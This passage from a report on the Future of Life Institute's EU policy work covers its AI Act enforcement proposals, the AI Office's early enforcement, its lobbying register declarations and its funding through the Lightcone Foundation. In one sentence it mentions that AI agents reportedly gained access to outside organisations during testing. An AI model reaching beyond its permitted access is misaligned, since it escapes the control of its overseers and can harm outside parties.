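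His proposal on fines has a weaker legal basis. The Act mentions periodic penalties, which mount up until a company complies, but sets no procedure or maximum for them. Uuk asked the Commission to set both in its implementing rules. The two EU laws he cited as models, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, contain such provisions in the legislation itself, so the Commission might not be able to add them without going back to Parliament and the Council.

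Uuk also asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations and to let civil society groups submit evidence during investigations. This would make it easier for such groups to notice weak enforcement. FLI would also gain a formal way to take part in cases against the companies it ranks.

### Since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

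Since then, much of the office's public work has been explaining these events. In October Uuk told Jahangir that the AI Office could now use measures ranging from requests for information to fines, and that it had reportedly questioned companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He also said MEPs were again debating liability after AI agents reportedly gained access to outside organisations during testing. One of these MEPs was Axel Voss, whose wording FLI had borrowed for its 2022 amendments. Voss now thought the Commission was enforcing the Act too weakly.

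The office's newsletter has changed subject in the same way. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) covered criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 24 November 2026) covered the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It also summarised an open letter in which three other organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties.

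On 19 November, Uuk and Andrš responded for FLI to a second set of draft rules, which covers the AI Office's enforcement against AI systems, the products built on models. Their *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* supported the time limits for bringing cases and the safeguards on access to case files. It asked for equal treatment over procedural deadlines and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Uuk had made a similar request for complainants in April.

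## What FLI declared to the lobbying registers, 2020 to 2026

FLI does not publish a separate budget for its Brussels office. Its *Finances* page divides spending by type, such as grants and personnel, and not by place. The best evidence of what FLI spends on lobbying in Europe is in the EU Transparency Register, which it joined in June 2021, and the German lobby register, which it joined in January 2022. Its US tax returns offer a partial check on both.

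### The EU register's rules

The Commission, Parliament and Council run the Transparency Register together. No law obliges lobbyists to register, but they must do so before they can meet Commissioners or apply for a pass to the Parliament's buildings. Registered organisations must update their entries at least once a year with figures for their latest financial year. Each does this on its own date, so the register never shows everyone's spending for the same period.

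The official site does not keep old figures in a form that can be compared over time. LobbyFacts, a website run by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, has therefore collected data from the register daily since 2012, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

Since 20 September 2021, organisations that call themselves non-commercial have not had to declare a lobbying budget. They declare their total budget and name their main funders instead. Companies and trade associations must still declare what they spend on lobbying, in bands such as €100,000 to €199,999. The two campaign groups behind LobbyFacts want everyone to declare a lobbying budget.

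LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* shows an example of an entry under the new rules. The Future Society, which also works on AI policy, declared a total budget of €1,990,992 for 2023 and named its major donors, including FLI, which gave €365,000.

For a group like FLI, the change made it easier to trace donors but harder to find lobbying costs. FLI's total budget is a poor guide to its lobbying spending, because little of it goes to Brussels. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which reproduces data from FLI's tax returns, lists expenses of $379 million for 2022, when the European team had at most three members. More than two-fifths of that went to a related foundation in a single transfer.

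### The figures for 2020 and 2024

FLI registered three months before the rules changed, so it had to declare its lobbying costs for 2020. Copies of its entry show €17,500. This is almost certainly the midpoint of the €10,000 to €24,999 range, since registrants at that level chose a range and did not enter an exact sum.

The 2020 figure also predates the office. FLI's total expenses that year were $468,809, and ProPublica lists no salaries among them.

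FLI did not have to state a lobbying figure for 2021, 2022 or 2023, when the EU negotiated most of the AI Act. It voluntarily declared €446,619 for 2024, which it said covered salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. That is about as much as FLI's total income in 2020. Lobbying spending was higher in 2024 than in 2020 mostly because FLI had no European staff in 2020 and had an office by 2024. The increase does not show whether spending rose or fell during the negotiations.

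The EU lobbying figure looks plausible given FLI's US tax return for 2024, reproduced by Siviq, a website with data on American non-profits. FLI reported spending $1,573,199 on policy work in Europe that year, and the EU lobbying figure is a little under a third of this at 2024 exchange rates. The rest could include work in Britain and at the United Nations in Geneva, and policy research that FLI did not regard as lobbying.

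On the same return, FLI listed $36,665 under lobbying in Europe, less than a tenth of what it declared in Brussels. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the EU register defines lobbying much more broadly than US tax law does. The register includes indirect activities, such as research and events meant to influence policy. US tax law counts attempts to influence legislation, but generally not attempts to influence how officials enforce a law, and by 2024 the Brussels office was turning to enforcement.

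The return also lists a payment of $439,130 (about €406,000) to Dentons US for "strategic and lobbying consulting". Most of it was probably for work in the United States. If the whole payment were the Dentons fee in the EU figure, only about €41,000 of that figure would be left for the salaries of everyone who lobbied the EU.

### Staff and meetings

In its entry of May 2025, FLI declared six people who worked on EU lobbying. Three spent 75 per cent of their time on it, one spent 50 per cent, and two spent 25 per cent. The register converts this into full-time equivalents (FTE), a measure in which two people working half-time count as one:

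(3 × 0.75) + (1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.25) = 3.25 FTE

Six is more than the number of people with clearly European jobs at FLI, so the count probably included some staff with wider responsibilities.

Dividing the €446,619 spent in 2024 by the May 2025 staffing figure of 3.25 gives about €137,000. This is not an average salary, because the two figures come from different periods and part of the money went to Dentons, whose consultants do not count as FLI staff. Even without those problems, the result would be the cost of a full year of lobbying time, which nobody on the list worked.

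Better evidence on pay is available. FLI paid Brakel $182,853 in 2024, plus $20,773 in other compensation, for a job that covered policy worldwide.

FLI's record in the register also includes seven high-level meetings with the Commission, a category that covers Commissioners, their private offices and the heads of departments. By comparison, BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, has had around 600 since 2014, and the Italian arms manufacturer Leonardo over 100, according to LobbyControl. The count measures FLI's access to senior people rather than how much it lobbied, because it leaves out most contact with the junior officials who draft the rules, and all contact with MEPs and their advisers, to whom FLI addressed much of its work on the AI Act.

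### The German register

Germany's register covers lobbying of the federal parliament (the Bundestag) and the federal government, which votes on EU laws in the Council. FLI's first entry is dated 31 January 2022, the month Brakel and Uuk said they hoped to do more with national governments.

| Financial year | Declared spending | Declared staff | Lobbyists named | Gifts from the Lightcone Foundation |
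|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €20,001–30,000 | 1 to 10 people | Brakel, Hehir | None |
| 2024 | €40,001–50,000 | 0.08 FTE | Brakel, Hehir, Tegmark | About €20.2 million |
| 2025 | €0 | 0.00 FTE | Brakel, Hehir, Tegmark | About €38.5 million |

FLI has used Brakel's email address as its contact throughout and has not named Uuk as a lobbyist in any of these three entries. Tegmark also appears as one of FLI's legal representatives, with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre.

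The 2024 figures in Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) also show why dividing spending by staff is misleading. An FTE of 0.08 is about four weeks of one person's working year. Dividing FLI's German lobbying spending by that figure gives at least €500,000 per full-time lobbyist, but consultants, events or travel probably account for most of the money.

FLI's aims in Germany at first followed the agenda of the Brussels office. Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2023) lists the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive. In June 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act, FLI narrowed its aim on the act to the regulation of general-purpose AI models, according to Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024). On the same day it added a treaty on autonomous weapons (Lobbyregister's *Internationales abkommen zu Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2024)). It no longer listed the liability directive,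 although it had asked the Commission that March to revive the proposal.

A year later FLI wanted changes to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex* (2025) records that FLI wanted the code to require checks by qualified and independent outsiders. FLI entered this aim on 30 June 2025, only ten days before the Commission published the finished code. By February 2026 FLI still listed EU legislation among its general interests, but its only remaining specific aim in the German register was the weapons treaty, which was in Hehir's field.

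FLI's Lobbyregister entry of 30 June 2026 lists zero spending and staff time for 2025. These figures are doubtful, because FLI also described its work in Germany as occasional events and direct meetings with politicians, and said it lobbied both by itself and through third parties. One third party was FTI Consulting, which in August 2025 registered an assignment from FLI to follow the German debate on autonomous weapons and to arrange meetings and events with members of the Bundestag, ministry staff and others, according to Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines Abkommens über Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2025).

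FLI had three named lobbyists and a hired consultancy, so its lobbying in Germany in 2025 is unlikely to have cost nothing. It may have paid FTI only in 2026, or assumed that FTI would report the money. Its own staff may have spent so little time on Germany that the figure rounded to zero.

### Who pays for the office

The German entries are more useful on donors. In 2025, the Lightcone Foundation gave FLI an unrestricted donation of between €38,460,001 and €38,470,000. Gifts to FLI from all sources came to at most €38.5 million that year, so all other donors together gave no more than about €40,000. Lightcone also provided nearly all of the gifts in 2024.

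Lightcone's US tax return for 2022, the year of its creation, names Max Tegmark as president, Aguirre as secretary, Chita-Tegmark as treasurer and Jaan Tallinn as a director. All four are founders and board members of FLI, so Lightcone is not an outside donor in the ordinary sense. The return, reproduced by Siviq, shows that Lightcone received $162,587,667 from related organisations that year. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile for people seeking grants, lists a grant of the same amount from FLI to establish Lightcone. It dates the grant to 2025, but Lightcone's own return is better evidence for the year.

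FLI moved part of its fortune into Lightcone, a foundation that its own board members ran, and Lightcone now pays for FLI's work. FLI says on its finances page that new and individual donors gave $85,000 in 2024 and that its endowment covered the rest of its spending. Its US tax return for that year supports this, with only $86,620 of the $21.1 million in contributions listed under "all other contributions". FLI held $6.3 million in assets at the end of 2024, about a third of a year's spending, so the Brussels office depends on continued transfers from Lightcone.

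Lightcone's return also lists a "Future of Life Institute Europe" among its related organisations. This is a grantmaking body with an address in Geneva, not the Brussels office.

Most of the fortune came from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave FLI a large quantity of Shiba Inu, another cryptocurrency. FLI calls him its largest donor "by far". *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) put the gift at more than half a billion dollars. FLI reported contributions of $670.5 million for 2021 but lost $123.6 million on sales of assets that year, which probably explains why estimates of the gift vary.

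Buterin expected FLI to raise only $10 million to $25 million from the tokens, because so few people were buying them. FLI raised nearly $500 million, according to TodayOnChain's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group that cashed out*. He has since said he is worried by FLI's move into cultural and political action. FLI says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and his criticism is some evidence that this is true.

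Other donors matter much less to the office. Elon Musk funded FLI's first research grants soon after 2014, years before it had staff in Brussels. Tallinn has donated and sits on the board, and FLI names him as the only donor who influences its positions. FLI refuses donations from large technology companies and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks.

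### Compared with the technology companies

The companies whose products FLI wants the EU to regulate declare far more than FLI does. According to a June 2026 count by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta declared at least €10 million a year for EU lobbying, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Meta's figure is at least 22 times what FLI declared for 2024. Together, the 23 biggest spenders in the technology industry declared €73 million, over 160 times as much as FLI.

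These ratios are rough. FLI chose to declare an exact sum for 2024, while the companies chose to declare ranges, and the campaigners used the bottom of each range. The companies' figures were the latest available on 11 May 2026, so many cover a later year than FLI's. Both sides' figures may also omit some of what they spend on influence. Companies support trade associations, which declare separate budgets, and FLI funds groups such as The Future Society, which also does work other than lobbying the EU.

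The companies also lobby on much more than AI. Meta, for example, has fought EU rules on data protection and online content, and Microsoft has pressed for faster permits for data centres. FLI's EU work is almost entirely about AI. Companies don't have to disclose how much of their lobbying budgets they spend on the AI Act, so the gap on that law could be much smaller than 22 to 1. FLI is still unlikely to have matched the companies' spending on it, since Meta alone could spend a tenth of its declared budget on AI and still outspend FLI.

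No one routinely audits the declarations either. After the campaigners complained about the 2025 figures, the register's staff found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported their spending. The campaigners also removed 16 entries from the 2026 count because the sums seemed too high. They have an interest in showing that corporate lobbying is growing, but the budgets they added up were declared by the companies themselves.

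FLI's figure looks fairly plausible beside some of the entries the campaigners questioned. The airline KLM declared three full-time equivalent lobbyists and a Brussels office on a budget of €100,000 to €199,999, which the campaigners thought too low. Leonardo declared seven lobbyists on €300,000 to €399,999. FLI declared a larger budget than either for 3.25 full-time equivalents, although the rules did not require it to declare a budget.
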